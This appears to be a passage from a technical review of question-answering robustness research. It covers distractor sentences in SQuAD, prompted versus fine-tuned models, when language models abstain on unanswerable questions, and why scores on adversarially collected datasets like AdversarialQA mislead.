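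Models also rank differently on AddSentDiverse than on AddSent. Gui and colleagues tested ten models, whose average F1 fell from 83.1 on clean passages to 32.5 with distractors. The four pretrained transformers led the six older networks by 9 points on clean passages but by only 4 with distractors. DrQA, a 2017 system, scored 79.6 on clean passages and 40.6 with distractors, where it beat BERT by 8 points. On Jia and Liang's AddSent passages, BERT had scored far above the best 2017 systems. Pretraining therefore appears to improve robustness a great deal on AddSent but hardly at all on AddSentDiverse.

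### Prompted GPT models against fine-tuned models

Chen and colleagues tested three models from OpenAI's API, text-davinci-001 from the GPT-3 series and text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 from GPT-3.5. Each GPT score is the mean over three prompts. The fine-tuned models include BERT and two stronger pretrained transformers, DeBERTa and LUKE. BERT's scores exactly match those Gui and colleagues published two years earlier, so both sets probably come from the same run.

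The table gives F1 on SQuAD 1.1, with the GPT models tested one-shot. The last column is the drop in F1 as a share of the clean score. For BERT, this is (87.1 − 32.5) / 87.1, or 63%.

| Model | Clean | With distractor | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, prompted | 88.2 | 70.8 | 17.4 | 20% |
| text-davinci-001, prompted | 85.0 | 67.7 | 17.3 | 20% |
| LUKE, fine-tuned | 95.2 | 57.5 | 37.7 | 40% |
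| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 93.7 | 46.4 | 47.3 | 50% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 87.1 | 32.5 | 54.6 | 63% |

The most telling pair is text-davinci-003 and BERT. They start about one point apart, so a difference in ordinary reading skill can't explain why they end up 38 points apart. LUKE starts seven points above text-davinci-003 and finishes 13 below it. Exact match gives the same picture, with text-davinci-003 falling from 74.5 to 57.9 and BERT from 79.3 to 27.9. Changing the prompt moved the one-shot scores of the two GPT models in the table by only about two points, far too little to close the gap. (Zero-shot scores varied much more, largely because of how the models phrased their replies.)

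The GPT scores also help show how faulty the test is. If most of the distractors had contradicted the right answer, a model could have reached 71 only by luck. Most of the items must therefore be answerable as intended, and most of BERT's failures are real errors.

A loss of 17 points is still large. Text-davinci-003 fell 11.8 points short of a perfect score on clean passages and 29.3 points short with a distractor, about two and a half times as much. The best fine-tuned model's errors grew by a similar factor on Jia and Liang's passages, but the tests differ too much for the similarity to be meaningful.

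### The same test on SQuAD 2.0

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on 5,129 questions from SQuAD 2.0. TextFlint skips unanswerable questions, so all of them have an answer in the passage.

| Model | Clean | With distractor | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, one-shot | 87.5 | 69.8 | 17.7 | 20% |
| text-davinci-001, one-shot | 80.0 | 63.4 | 16.6 | 21% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 80.4 | 34.3 | 46.1 | 57% |
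| SpanBERT, fine-tuned | 89.3 | 30.9 | 58.4 | 65% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.9 | 28.4 | 59.5 | 68% |

The GPT results barely differ from those on SQuAD 1.1. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the answerable half of SQuAD 2.0 consists of SQuAD 1.1 questions, so many of the items are the same.

The fine-tuned results are more surprising, because the models scored lower with distractors on SQuAD 2.0 than on SQuAD 1.1. DeBERTa fell from 46.4 to 28.4, and SpanBERT, a variant of BERT trained to predict whole phrases, fell from 50.9 to 30.9. Training on SQuAD 2.0 ought to make a model less likely to choose a distractor, since the best-matching phrase is wrong for tens of thousands of its training questions.

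The models fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0 may have lost points by abstaining. They can decline to answer, and abstaining on an answerable question scores zero, the same as giving the distractor's answer. A passage with a near-miss sentence closely resembles the passages on which SQuAD 2.0 rewards abstention. F1 scores don't distinguish between these two errors, so the SQuAD 1.1 figures are better evidence on distraction.

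### Does training on SQuAD teach a model to match words?

Fine-tuning on SQuAD probably explains the gap, since picking the sentence that best matches the question seldom produces a wrong answer there. Fine-tuned models are trained on tens of thousands of SQuAD questions, and each correct guess reinforces this habit, whereas prompted models are given at most a few.

Wang and Bansal's retraining experiment supports this. The same network's AddSent score rose from 42.5 to 77.0 once a fifth of its training examples penalized matching, and it stayed at that level when the distractors were moved or named different people. The network evidently had the capacity to tell a distractor from an answer, but training on SQuAD alone had not required it to. Adding features that marked synonyms and antonyms raised the score to 78.9. About 64% of the remaining errors were on questions that the model also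 got wrong without a distractor, and in a third of them the model still chose an answer from the distractor. The experiment is limited because closely related programs generated the training and test distractors.

If SQuAD-style examples encourage matching, three in the prompt might do more harm than one, and the GPT scores provide weaker evidence of this. With three examples instead of one, text-davinci-003 rose from 88.2 to 89.6 on clean passages but fell from 70.8 to 68.0 on passages with a distractor. For text-davinci-001, the clean score rose by 0.4 and the distractor score fell by 1.8. These changes are small and could come from the particular examples chosen, and Chen and colleagues describe robustness as roughly constant across the settings.

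It is hard to attribute the difference to fine-tuning, mainly because the two groups of models also differ in many other ways. The GPT-3 series has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as a base-sized BERT, and its developers trained it on far more text. Either difference could make a model better at noticing that "Champ Bowl 40" isn't Super Bowl 50. Developers may also have trained the GPT models on reading comprehension data, perhaps even SQuAD, in which case it would be false to say that these models were never fine-tuned on SQuAD.

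Fine-tuned models can also do much better than this comparison suggests. The best of the nineteen that Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned on SQuAD lost only 8.8 points on AddOneSent passages with a distractor. Those distractors were cleaner than TextFlint's, and choosing the best of nineteen models makes the result look better, but a model fine-tuned on SQuAD can clearly still ignore most distractors. Fine-tuning probably does encourage matching, though a strong enough model seems able to avoid much of that effect. Measuring how much fine-tuning contributes would require testing the same large model on the same passages, both prompted and fine-tuned on SQuAD.

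### Later GPT models were no harder to distract

Newer models do not always resist distractors better. Text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-003 lost nearly the same number of points with a distractor. Between the two, OpenAI had moved to a new base model trained on large amounts of code as well as text, and had added reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for replies that people prefer. Scores rose by three points both with and without a distractor.

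Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, extended the comparison to code-davinci-002, the base model (without instruction training) from which OpenAI built the GPT-3.5 series, and to gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI tuned for chat. Each cell gives F1 on clean passages, F1 with a distractor, and the drop between them.

| Model | One-shot | Three-shot |
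|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 85.0 → 67.7 (−17.3) | 85.4 → 65.9 (−19.5) |
| code-davinci-002 | 86.6 → 75.5 (−11.1) | 86.6 → 67.7 (−18.9) |
| text-davinci-002 | 58.8 → 47.4 (−11.4) | 82.7 → 62.0 (−20.7) |
| text-davinci-003 | 88.2 → 70.8 (−17.4) | 89.6 → 68.0 (−21.6) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 80.3 → 58.4 (−21.9) | 80.7 → 58.0 (−22.7) |

In the three-shot column, the steadier of the two, all five models lose between 19 and 23 points, and the newest, gpt-3.5-turbo, loses the most. Ye and colleagues conclude that robustness in reading comprehension has not changed significantly from one generation to the next, and the figures support this.

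The two small one-shot losses are weak evidence against that. The score for text-davinci-002 started so low, and varied so widely between prompts, that it mostly reflects trouble with the format. The figure for code-davinci-002 comes from only 100 questions, so it has a margin of error of about four points either way from the choice of questions alone. Its exact-match results are even odder, because the one-shot score hardly falls and the three-shot scores match the F1 scores to the last digit, probably through a copying error. Ye and colleagues used 1,000 questions for text-davinci-001 and the whole set for text-davinci-003. A sample of 1,000 could still miss a difference of two or three points between those models, but not a large one.

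Chen and colleagues suggest that the supervised part of instruction tuning may reproduce the weaknesses of ordinary fine-tuning, because both train a model on labelled examples of particular tasks. If so, the base model should be the most robust of the five. It was in the one-shot setting, but with three examples it lost 18.9 points, almost as much as text-davinci-001. The data neither confirm the suggestion nor rule out a modest effect. But they make it unlikely that instruction tuning is what protects GPT models from distractors, since the only model without it did at least as well as the others.

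### Llama 3 and the models since

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) later tested Meta's models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, each before and after instruction training, on Jia and Liang's own passages, now called Adversarial SQuAD. It also tested them on Dynabench SQuAD, a set of questions that people wrote to defeat a live model. The models scored substantially lower on both than on ordinary SQuAD. Instruction training did not change this pattern, which agrees with the GPT results.

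Adversarial SQuAD is the relevant test here. Dynabench SQuAD has harder questions but no decoys, so a lower score on it doesn't show that a model was distracted. Meta plotted the Adversarial SQuAD scores on a chart without listing them, so readers can't tell whether the 405-billion-parameter model lost five points or twenty, or how much less it lost than the smallest model.

Meta found no such gap in paraphrase recognition, where the Llama 3 models did about as well on the PAWS test as on ordinary questions. PAWS pairs sentences that share nearly all their words but may differ in meaning, such as one about a flight from Boston to Denver and one about a flight from Denver to Boston. Earlier models tended to label such pairs equivalent because the words matched.

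The models passed PAWS but not AddSent, which is surprising because relying on shared words leads to errors on both. In PAWS, the model is explicitly told to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. In AddSent, it has to find a name or a date, and must notice without being told that one candidate sentence concerns a different person or year. A model might be able to make this comparison but not do so unless the question calls for it. That would fit the Llama 3 results, but a direct test would have to give the same model both tasks on the same sentences. Familiarity with the PAWS data is another possible explanation.

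Llama 3 dates from 2024, and models have improved enormously since then. The AddSent passages are still in use, but Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's 2026 project ran them on ELECTRA, which is smaller than almost any model now in service. None of the GPT or Llama models above is a reasoning model, trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Such a model could check each candidate sentence against the question, as AddSent items require, and might make very few of these errors. That isn't certain, since the later GPT models lost as much as the earlier ones. A current model could be tested inexpensively on the 787 altered AddOneSent passages, but the tester would also need to score it on the same questions without the distractor and check how many wrong answers named the decoy.

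## Can language models tell when a SQuAD 2.0 passage holds no answer?

Instruction-tuned models can usually tell when a SQuAD 2.0 passage holds no answer, but whether they decline to answer depends heavily on the prompt. Three models from 2022 and 2023 abstained on 82% to 88% of the unanswerable questions when the prompt included that option, and on 23% to 30% when it didn't. Later tests showed that training a model to reason step by step can make it abstain less often, though most of that evidence comes from other kinds of questions.

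### What the overall score hides

The SQuAD 2.0 development set has 5,928 answerable questions and 5,945 unanswerable ones, according to *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). A program that always abstains therefore scores 50.1 overall, while one that never abstains and answers every answerable question perfectly scores 49.9. Readers can't distinguish these opposite behaviors from the overall score alone.

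Two other measures can distinguish a program that always abstains from one that never does. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. The first program has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, while the second has a recall of zero. Researchers often combine precision (P) and recall (R) with the formula 2PR / (P + R). The result is also called F1, but here it is called abstention F1 because it doesn't measure word overlap or whether the model's answers are right.

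Flan-UL2, an instruction-tuned Google model with 20 billion parameters, shows how much the overall score can hide. With a plain prompt that only asked for an answer, it scored 62.3 F1 on the whole development set and 94.7 on the answerable questions. Since only an abstention earns credit on an unanswerable question, these two scores determine its abstention recall:

(11,873 × 62.3 − 5,928 × 94.7) / 5,945 ≈ 30%

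Flan-UL2 did excellently on the answerable questions, but it also answered 70% of the questions it should have declined, which brought its overall score down to 62.3. A model that declined every unanswerable question but scored only 24.5 on the answerable half would have had the same overall score.

### Telling the model that it may abstain

In 2018, the best system scored about 20 points lower on SQuAD 2.0 than on SQuAD 1.1, a gap that fine-tuned transformers soon closed. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) describe recent language models as better than people on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. They add that unanswerable questions from people who were really looking for information remained difficult.

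A model fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0 has seen tens of thousands of questions that it should decline to answer, but a prompted model may have no indication that abstaining is an option. To test how much this matters, Slobodkin and colleagues added one sentence to the plain prompt: "If it cannot be answered based on the passage, reply 'unanswerable'." The table shows results for three instruction-tuned models without and with that sentence. None of the prompts included solved examples. Recall is calculated as above.

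| Model | F1 on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL, 11 billion parameters | 94.3 → 92.3 | 23% → 87% |
| Flan-UL2, 20 billion | 94.7 → 93.2 | 30% → 88% |
| OPT-IML, 30 billion | 93.2 → 84.9 | 28% → 82% |

The extra sentence raised recall roughly threefold or more. It lowered the two Flan models' scores on answerable questions by two points or less. OPT-IML's score fell by eight points because it began to abstain on questions that the passage did answer, and its abstention precision fell from nearly 100% to about 89%.

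A recall of 88% is also closer to the maximum than it seems, since roughly 7% of the questions labelled unanswerable do have an answer. With the extra sentence, Flan-UL2 scored 90.5 overall, slightly above the human score of 89.5 on the test set.

The wording of the instruction also matters. On a separate sample of 400 questions, Flan-T5-XXL had an exact match of 85.0 with the sentence quoted above, 78.0 when told to reply "N/A" if there was no correct answer, and 60.5 when told to reply "IDK" if it didn't know. The last drop may be partly because "IDK" is a slightly different request, since a model may have a guess about something the passage leaves out. The Flan models may also have learned the label "unanswerable" in training, which covered many question-answering datasets, probably including SQuAD 2.0.

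Adding solved examples to the prompt can raise or lower a model's abstention F1. When the plain prompt included two examples, both answerable, OPT-IML's abstention F1 fell from 43.9 to 10.0, perhaps because the examples suggested that every question has an answer. Flan-UL2's rose from 46.3 to 67.7 with the same kind of examples. Instructions that stated the option to abstain worked at least as well as an unanswerable example. For OPT-IML they worked much better, with an abstention F1 of 75.0 against 58.1.

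Slobodkin and colleagues counted a reply as an abstention if it matched a list of phrases such as "unknown" or "answer not in context". They wrote the list after reading the models' replies, so it probably missed few abstentions, but any that were worded unusually would have counted as answers.

### Signs of a missing answer inside the model

The plain prompt is an instruction to answer, so a made-up answer doesn't prove that the model failed to detect that the passage held no answer. Slobodkin and colleagues looked for evidence of detection in the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a network computes as it processes text. Using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, they trained a simple linear classifier to predict whether a question was answerable from the last layer's hidden state as the model produced the first piece of its reply.

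With the plain prompt, the classifier reached an F1 of 89.9 for Flan-T5-XXL, 90.4 for Flan-UL2 and 82.8 for OPT-IML. The models' replies to the same prompt scored 37.3, 46.3 and 43.9. The classifier did about as well as the models did when the prompt let them abstain, so most of the information needed to decline was present even when the model answered.

This doesn't quite show that the models had detected a missing answer. A classifier trained on 800 labelled examples might instead learn to recognise the writing style of unanswerable questions. Slobodkin and colleagues compared their results with those of a classifier trained on the network's first layer, which scored between 39 and 48, but this is a weak control because the first layer carries no information about the question or the passage.

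Testing the classifiers on other datasets gives better evidence. Those trained on SQuAD 2.0 also worked, though less well, on two datasets whose unanswerable questions come from pairing an ordinary question with the wrong paragraphs, where question style would be of little help. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses more controlled test data, made up of counterfactual pairs of queries, one that a model should answer and one that it shouldn't.

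Slobodkin and colleagues also tested whether Flan-UL2 uses this signal. They altered its hidden state at the first step of the reply so that no linear classifier could recover whether the question was answerable. Abstention F1 fell from 50.1 to 31.2, corresponding to a drop in recall from about 34% to 19%. F1 on answerable questions fell by only 2.3 points, so the change had not simply damaged the model's reading. Flan-UL2 evidently relies on the signal when it abstains, but with a plain prompt the signal is often too weak to outweigh the instruction to answer.

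The models' lower-ranked replies also suggest that they can tell when a passage holds no answer. Beam search, a common decoding method, keeps several candidate replies and returns the most probable. For unanswerable questions, the discarded candidates often included an abstention, though the exact frequency is unclear. Slobodkin and colleagues report that accepting an abstention from any of three candidates raised Flan-UL2's abstention F1 from 50.1 to 65.4, but their question-answering scores for the same experiment imply a gain of only about a point.

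### AbstentionBench and its averages

Chat models reply in full sentences and can decline to answer in many ways, so a list of phrases is no longer enough to detect this. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) instead used a language model as the judge. The benchmark combines 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, and was run on 20 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama 3.

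The SQuAD 2.0 prompt instructs the model to use "only information given in the context" but doesn't mention declining to answer. In one item, the passage describes annual events at the University of Chicago, including a winter festival in January and a scavenger hunt in May, and the question is what the university holds every February. Qwen 2.5, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, correctly replied that the passage mentions no February event.

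The other datasets test quite different things. Some contain questions that nobody can answer, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others contain questions that rest on a false assumption or leave out a patient's medical details. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on the medical set. A model's average over all of these datasets is therefore a poor guide to how it handles a SQuAD 2.0 passage.

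Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench*, a rerun of the benchmark in a collection of model tests hosted by the UK government, gives a separate figure for SQuAD 2.0. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024, abstained on 75.9% of the unanswerable questions (its recall). The earlier models abstained on roughly 30% without explicit permission to do so and roughly 88% with it. A result between the two is plausible for a prompt that confines the model to the passage. But the rerun used at most 100 questions per dataset, and if about half of them were unanswerable, the margin of error is about 12 points either way.

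The rerun also suggests that recall is not enough by itself. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because they found precision close to 100% on most datasets, but Inspect Evals measured a precision of 54% over the whole benchmark. If that held for SQuAD 2.0, where half the questions are unanswerable, Llama would be declining answerable questions almost as often as unanswerable ones, and its 76% recall would be very weak evidence that it can tell them apart. The rerun doesn't report precision for each dataset, so the figure for SQuAD 2.0 is unknown.

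The judge also adds uncertainty. Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the judge and labelled 300 replies by hand, half for refining the judge and half for testing it. The judge agreed with the human labels 88% of the time. *TIAR* (2026), a later paper that uses the same judge, reports 82.3%. Two larger judges were about equally accurate.

The judge recognised 83% of the replies that people had labelled as abstentions. If it missed the same share everywhere, a model that always abstained would have a measured recall of about 83%, and the best average of 71% would understate that model's true recall. The miss rate must vary, though, since some models scored above 90% on individual datasets. The judge's prompt also includes the dataset's label for whether the model should abstain, with a warning that it may be wrong. The label could make the judge more lenient towards a borderline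 reply.

Model size made almost no difference to recall. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had an average recall of 66%, 64% and 68%. Their accuracy on answerable questions was 70% for the smallest model and 74% for the two larger ones. Instruction training helped more, raising the 8-billion-parameter model's recall from 44% to 66%.

SQuAD 2.0 may be an exception to that last result. Kirichenko and colleagues group it with datasets whose context lacks a needed detail. They followed Tülu 3, a family of models based on Llama 3.1, through each stage of its training. Recall on this group got worse, most sharply when the models learned from example conversations, although it improved on most other groups. The researchers suggest that those conversations contained few questions of this kind.

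### Reasoning models that notice the gap and answer anyway

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from, and found that reasoning training made the models abstain less often. This happened even though a model that writes out its reasoning could check each part of a question against the passage and notice what is missing.

| Before → after reasoning training | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
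|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B → s1.1 | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |

The losses of 20 and 28 points average 24, which is the "24%" in the paper's summary. Both losses are averages over all the datasets, so the loss on SQuAD 2.0 could be larger or smaller.

In one failure, s1.1 answered an exam question about a ladder sliding down a wall after Kirichenko and colleagues had removed the sentences with the measurements. It wrote several times in its reasoning that the ladder's length was missing, tried 5 metres and then 6, and worked backwards from the answer choices. Its final answer was 6√2, with no sign of doubt. Across the benchmark, a judge that also read the reasoning found more expressions of uncertainty than one that read only the final reply.

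The test procedure may have contributed. When s1.1 finished reasoning or reached its length limit, the researchers started its reply with the words "Final Answer:", which favors answering over abstaining. Both reasoning models also learned from reasoning written by another model. Evidence on other training methods is less worrying. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered the Tülu models' average recall by only one or two points. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a recall of 66%, about the same as most of the large models without reasoning training, but there is no published version of o1 without that training to compare it with.

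More reasoning didn't help either. A larger word budget on maths and science questions made s1.1 more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Changing o1's effort setting had no consistent effect.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined this gap between reasoning and reply in five open reasoning models in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. They used maths problems that lacked a condition or contained an impossible one, and told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The models still abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems. In some failures the models invented the missing information, and in others they repeated the same reasoning until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens, or word pieces.

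The researchers then interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had been repeating itself, it could then abstain correctly. They also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the explanations were mostly right. These explanations are weak evidence, because the request reveals that something is wrong with the problem. Linear classifiers trained on the models' hidden states provide more convincing evidence. By the end of the reasoning, most could separate solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy.

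Liu and colleagues used this to develop a remedy that monitors the hidden states and steers the model towards abstaining when they indicate an unsolvable problem. Abstention rose to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on solvable problems changed by less than three points. Acting on an unreliable signal would have lost many more correct answers. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) also reports that one example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains.

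Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling models not to guess raised recall without much loss of precision. They nevertheless think the underlying problem is that models can't reason about uncertainty. These results suggest instead that much of the trouble on SQuAD 2.0 and Liu and colleagues' maths problems is that models fail to act on a gap they have already detected. That may not extend to AbstentionBench's harder datasets, where models may fail to notice the problem.

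All the models so far date from 2025 or earlier. Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP* (2026), a page that collects published results, lists scores for three somewhat newer models on AbstentionBench's unanswerable maths word problems. GPT-5.2 abstained on 67.9% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 on 62.3% each. None of the three abstained on a solvable problem. The percentages match 36 and 33 problems out of 53, so GPT-5.2's lead is probably three problems.

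Liu and colleagues measured 82% for Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, on problems from the same source, using their prompt that offered "I don't know" as a reply. The samples and scoring differ, but the comparison suggests that the newer models' recall also depends on which replies the prompt allows. However, word problems are a poor substitute for SQuAD 2.0 passages, and newer models have since replaced these too.

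### Does practice with unanswerable questions protect against distractors?

Tran and colleagues tested whether training a model to reject SQuAD 2.0's tempting wrong answers also helps it resist distractors. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT on either SQuAD 1.1 or SQuAD 2.0, then added a distractor sentence to the passages. The table shows how many F1 points each model lost on answerable questions.

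| Model | Trained on SQuAD 1.1 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 24.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| RoBERTa | 21.0 | 26.8 | 16.4 |
| SpanBERT | 22.9 | 26.8 | 15.5 |

Training on SQuAD 2.0 changed how models failed, even though it at first appears useless or harmful. When a distractor was added, the RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 1.1 switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 24.5% of questions. The RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 2.0 did so on only 8.0%, but switched from a right answer to an abstention on another 20.5%. This supports the earlier suspicion that abstentions explain why fine-tuned models did so badly with distractors on SQuAD 2.0.

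To remove that effect, Tran and colleagues made the models give their best answer even when abstention scored higher. The models trained on SQuAD 2.0 lost 5 to 7 fewer points than those trained on SQuAD 1.1. They also lost less on five datasets that the models had not trained on, an average of 11.4 points compared with 15.2.

Tran and colleagues call this "hidden robustness", since the right answer is often the model's second choice. But on the questions where a distractor had caused an abstention, the second choices scored only 43 to 48 F1, no better overall than the answers from the models trained on SQuAD 1.1. Many of these abstentions therefore replaced an answer that would have been wrong. Both count as failures in the scoring, but a user would usually prefer no answer to a wrong one.

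The distractors were also rough, because a program wrote them and no one corrected them. Tran and colleagues read 100 of them and judged 31 to be meaningless. The comparison between training sets is still fair, because both versions of each model were tested on the same distractors.

Distractors also affect unanswerable questions. With distractors added, BERT stopped abstaining on 10.4% of these questions and began abstaining on 7.4% that it had previously answered. Because the two changes nearly cancelled out, its score on these questions fell by only 2.9 points.

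Finally, Tran and colleagues tested distractors meant to make a model abstain. A program repeated most of the question as a statement, put "not" before an adjective and inserted a wrong answer. For a question about which choice people typically leave independent, it added that the "base64 choice is typically left not independent". The passage still contained the right answer, "encoding". The models trained on SQuAD 2.0 lost 57 to 61 F1 points and switched from a right answer to an abstention on 38% to 45% of questions.

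Tran and colleagues conclude that SQuAD 2.0 teaches models a shortcut of its own, which is to find the sentence that best matches the question and abstain if that sentence contradicts it, without considering the rest of the passage. The large number of new abstentions fits this explanation. But these distractors also share more words with the question than ordinary ones do, and the researchers didn't test them on models trained on SQuAD 1.1. Those models might have lost just as much by giving the wrong answer instead of abstaining.

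## What do later models' scores on AdversarialQA show?

Later fine-tuned models nearly match people on the AdversarialQA questions written against BiDAF but remain well behind them on those written against RoBERTa. The scores can help compare some models with each other, but they are poor evidence of how well any one model reads, because the dataset contains only questions that a particular model got wrong.

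### Scores on the three parts

The table gives F1 scores on the test questions in each part of AdversarialQA. The first four rows and the human scores come from Bartolo and colleagues. The other three rows come from *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), in which Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues also trained models on about 315,000 machine-written questions. BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA are the large versions.

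| Model and training data | BiDAF part | BERT part | RoBERTa part |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, SQuAD | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT, SQuAD | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa, SQuAD | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| RoBERTa, SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |
| RoBERTa, the same plus machine-written questions | 76.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 |
| ELECTRA, SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 76.5 | 68.1 | 58.0 |
| ELECTRA, the same plus machine-written questions | 76.9 | 70.3 | 61.0 |
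| People | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

Differences of a few points mean little here. For example, BERT scores 35.9 on the questions written to fool it, but Bartolo and colleagues report 29.4 elsewhere for retrained copies of the same model.

BiDAF did badly on all three parts, including the questions that workers wrote against other models. Every other model in the table did best on the BiDAF part and worst on the RoBERTa part. ELECTRA is the most informative case because the workers never saw its answers. Its scores followed the same order, so the order isn't just a result of testing models on their own failures.

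How hard the RoBERTa part is depends partly on the reader. People's scores fall in the same order as ELECTRA's, but they drop only 4.8 points from the BiDAF part to the RoBERTa part, while ELECTRA's drop 18.5 without the machine-written questions. Some of ELECTRA's drop therefore reflects questions that are harder for anyone. The rest could come from errors that ELECTRA shares with RoBERTa, which is also a pretrained transformer, or from inferences that people make better than either model. Scoring a prompted model separately on each part would be a cleaner test, because ELECTRA was trained on AdversarialQA's training questions.

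### Prompted models do relatively better than on SQuAD

Yuan et al. (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Robustness in NLP*, tested fine-tuned and prompted models on data unlike the fine-tuning data. For extractive question answering, they used SQuAD for training and AdversarialQA as one of the test sets. They give one AdversarialQA score per model, so their results can't show whether the dataset's three parts keep their order. Where a cell has two F1 scores, the first is zero-shot and the second is with solved SQuAD examples in the prompt.

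| Model | SQuAD | AdversarialQA |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base, fine-tuned | 93.1 | 51.2 |
| T5, 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 94.4 | 57.5 |
| T5, 3 billion, prompted | 46.6 → 35.5 | 18.9 → 17.2 |
| T0, 3 billion, instruction-tuned | 80.8 | 41.9 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion, prompted | 59.0 → 67.6 | 30.2 → 37.4 |
| text-davinci-003, prompted | 83.7 → 82.3 | 55.5 → 57.6 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, prompted | 81.2 → 82.8 | 50.5 → 50.8 |

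When given solved examples, text-davinci-003 matched the larger fine-tuned T5 on AdversarialQA, although it scored 12 points lower on SQuAD. The newer gpt-3.5-turbo did worse than text-davinci-003 on AdversarialQA, as it had with distractors. Taking the solved examples from AdversarialQA instead of SQuAD raised gpt-3.5-turbo's score to 54.3 but barely changed the scores of the other two models that Yuan et al. tested this way. They also tried three training methods meant to make fine-tuned models more robust, but none beat ordinary fine-tuning on AdversarialQA.

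The same pattern appears on ordinary questions. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, compared more than 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets, not including AdversarialQA. The best model on SQuAD, a fine-tuned one, beat the best model prompted with examples by more than ten points there, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. Fine-tuning on SQuAD evidently teaches models much that helps only on SQuAD. This could explain most of what Yuan et al. found, even if prompted models have no special resistance to adversarial questions.

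The drops in the table also exaggerate the difference in difficulty. SQuAD questions usually have several reference answers, while AdversarialQA questions have only one. When Bartolo and colleagues used a single reference for each SQuAD question, RoBERTa's score fell from about 94 to about 86.

### Bowman's case against absolute scores

Bowman argued that absolute scores on test sets like AdversarialQA are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". To illustrate his argument, suppose a model answers 9,500 of 10,000 questions correctly, and someone builds a new test from the 500 it got wrong.

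1. The model scores zero on the new test, although it is 95% accurate. Anyone could build such a test for any model that ever makes a mistake, so the zero contains no information about how often it makes them.

2. Similar models inherit low scores. Suppose a second model is also 95% accurate but makes 400 of the same 500 errors, perhaps because it learned from the same data. It scores 20%. A third model with the same accuracy, whose errors are unrelated to the first model's, would score about 95%. The three are equally accurate on the original questions, but their scores on the new test are 0%, 20% and 95%.

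3. Ambiguous questions can defeat careful people too. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 questions have a reference answer that a careful reader could reasonably reject, and that the first model misses 150 of these. They make up 2% of the original questions but 30% of the new test. Someone who reads perfectly but rejects those 150 reference answers would score 70%.

A better model makes the third problem worse. If the first model had made only 200 errors, including the same 150 on disputable questions, those questions would make up three quarters of the new test. Bowman points out that many disagreements between annotators are matters of judgment, so in principle someone could build a test on which a careful person scores zero.

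Bowman found papers that made this mistake with Adversarial NLI, a similar dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They used low scores on it as evidence that language models ignore negation. But the dataset's examples were selected because models failed on them, so a low score can't show how often models fail on negation in general.

AdversarialQA clearly shows the effect of shared errors. BERT and RoBERTa, trained on SQuAD, scored within a point of each other on ordinary SQuAD questions. RoBERTa beat BERT by 7.6 points on the questions workers had written against BERT, but BERT beat RoBERTa by 2.2 points on those written against RoBERTa. Each model still scored lower than the other on the questions written against it after both had trained on all three parts of the dataset.

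There is also evidence for the third step. In a three-person check of the test and validation questions, Bartolo and colleagues rejected as unanswerable 12% of those written against BiDAF, 15% of those written against BERT and 17% of those written against RoBERTa. They acknowledge that the filter may have removed some valid but difficult questions, but the trend is what one would expect if stronger models leave fewer clear errors to find.

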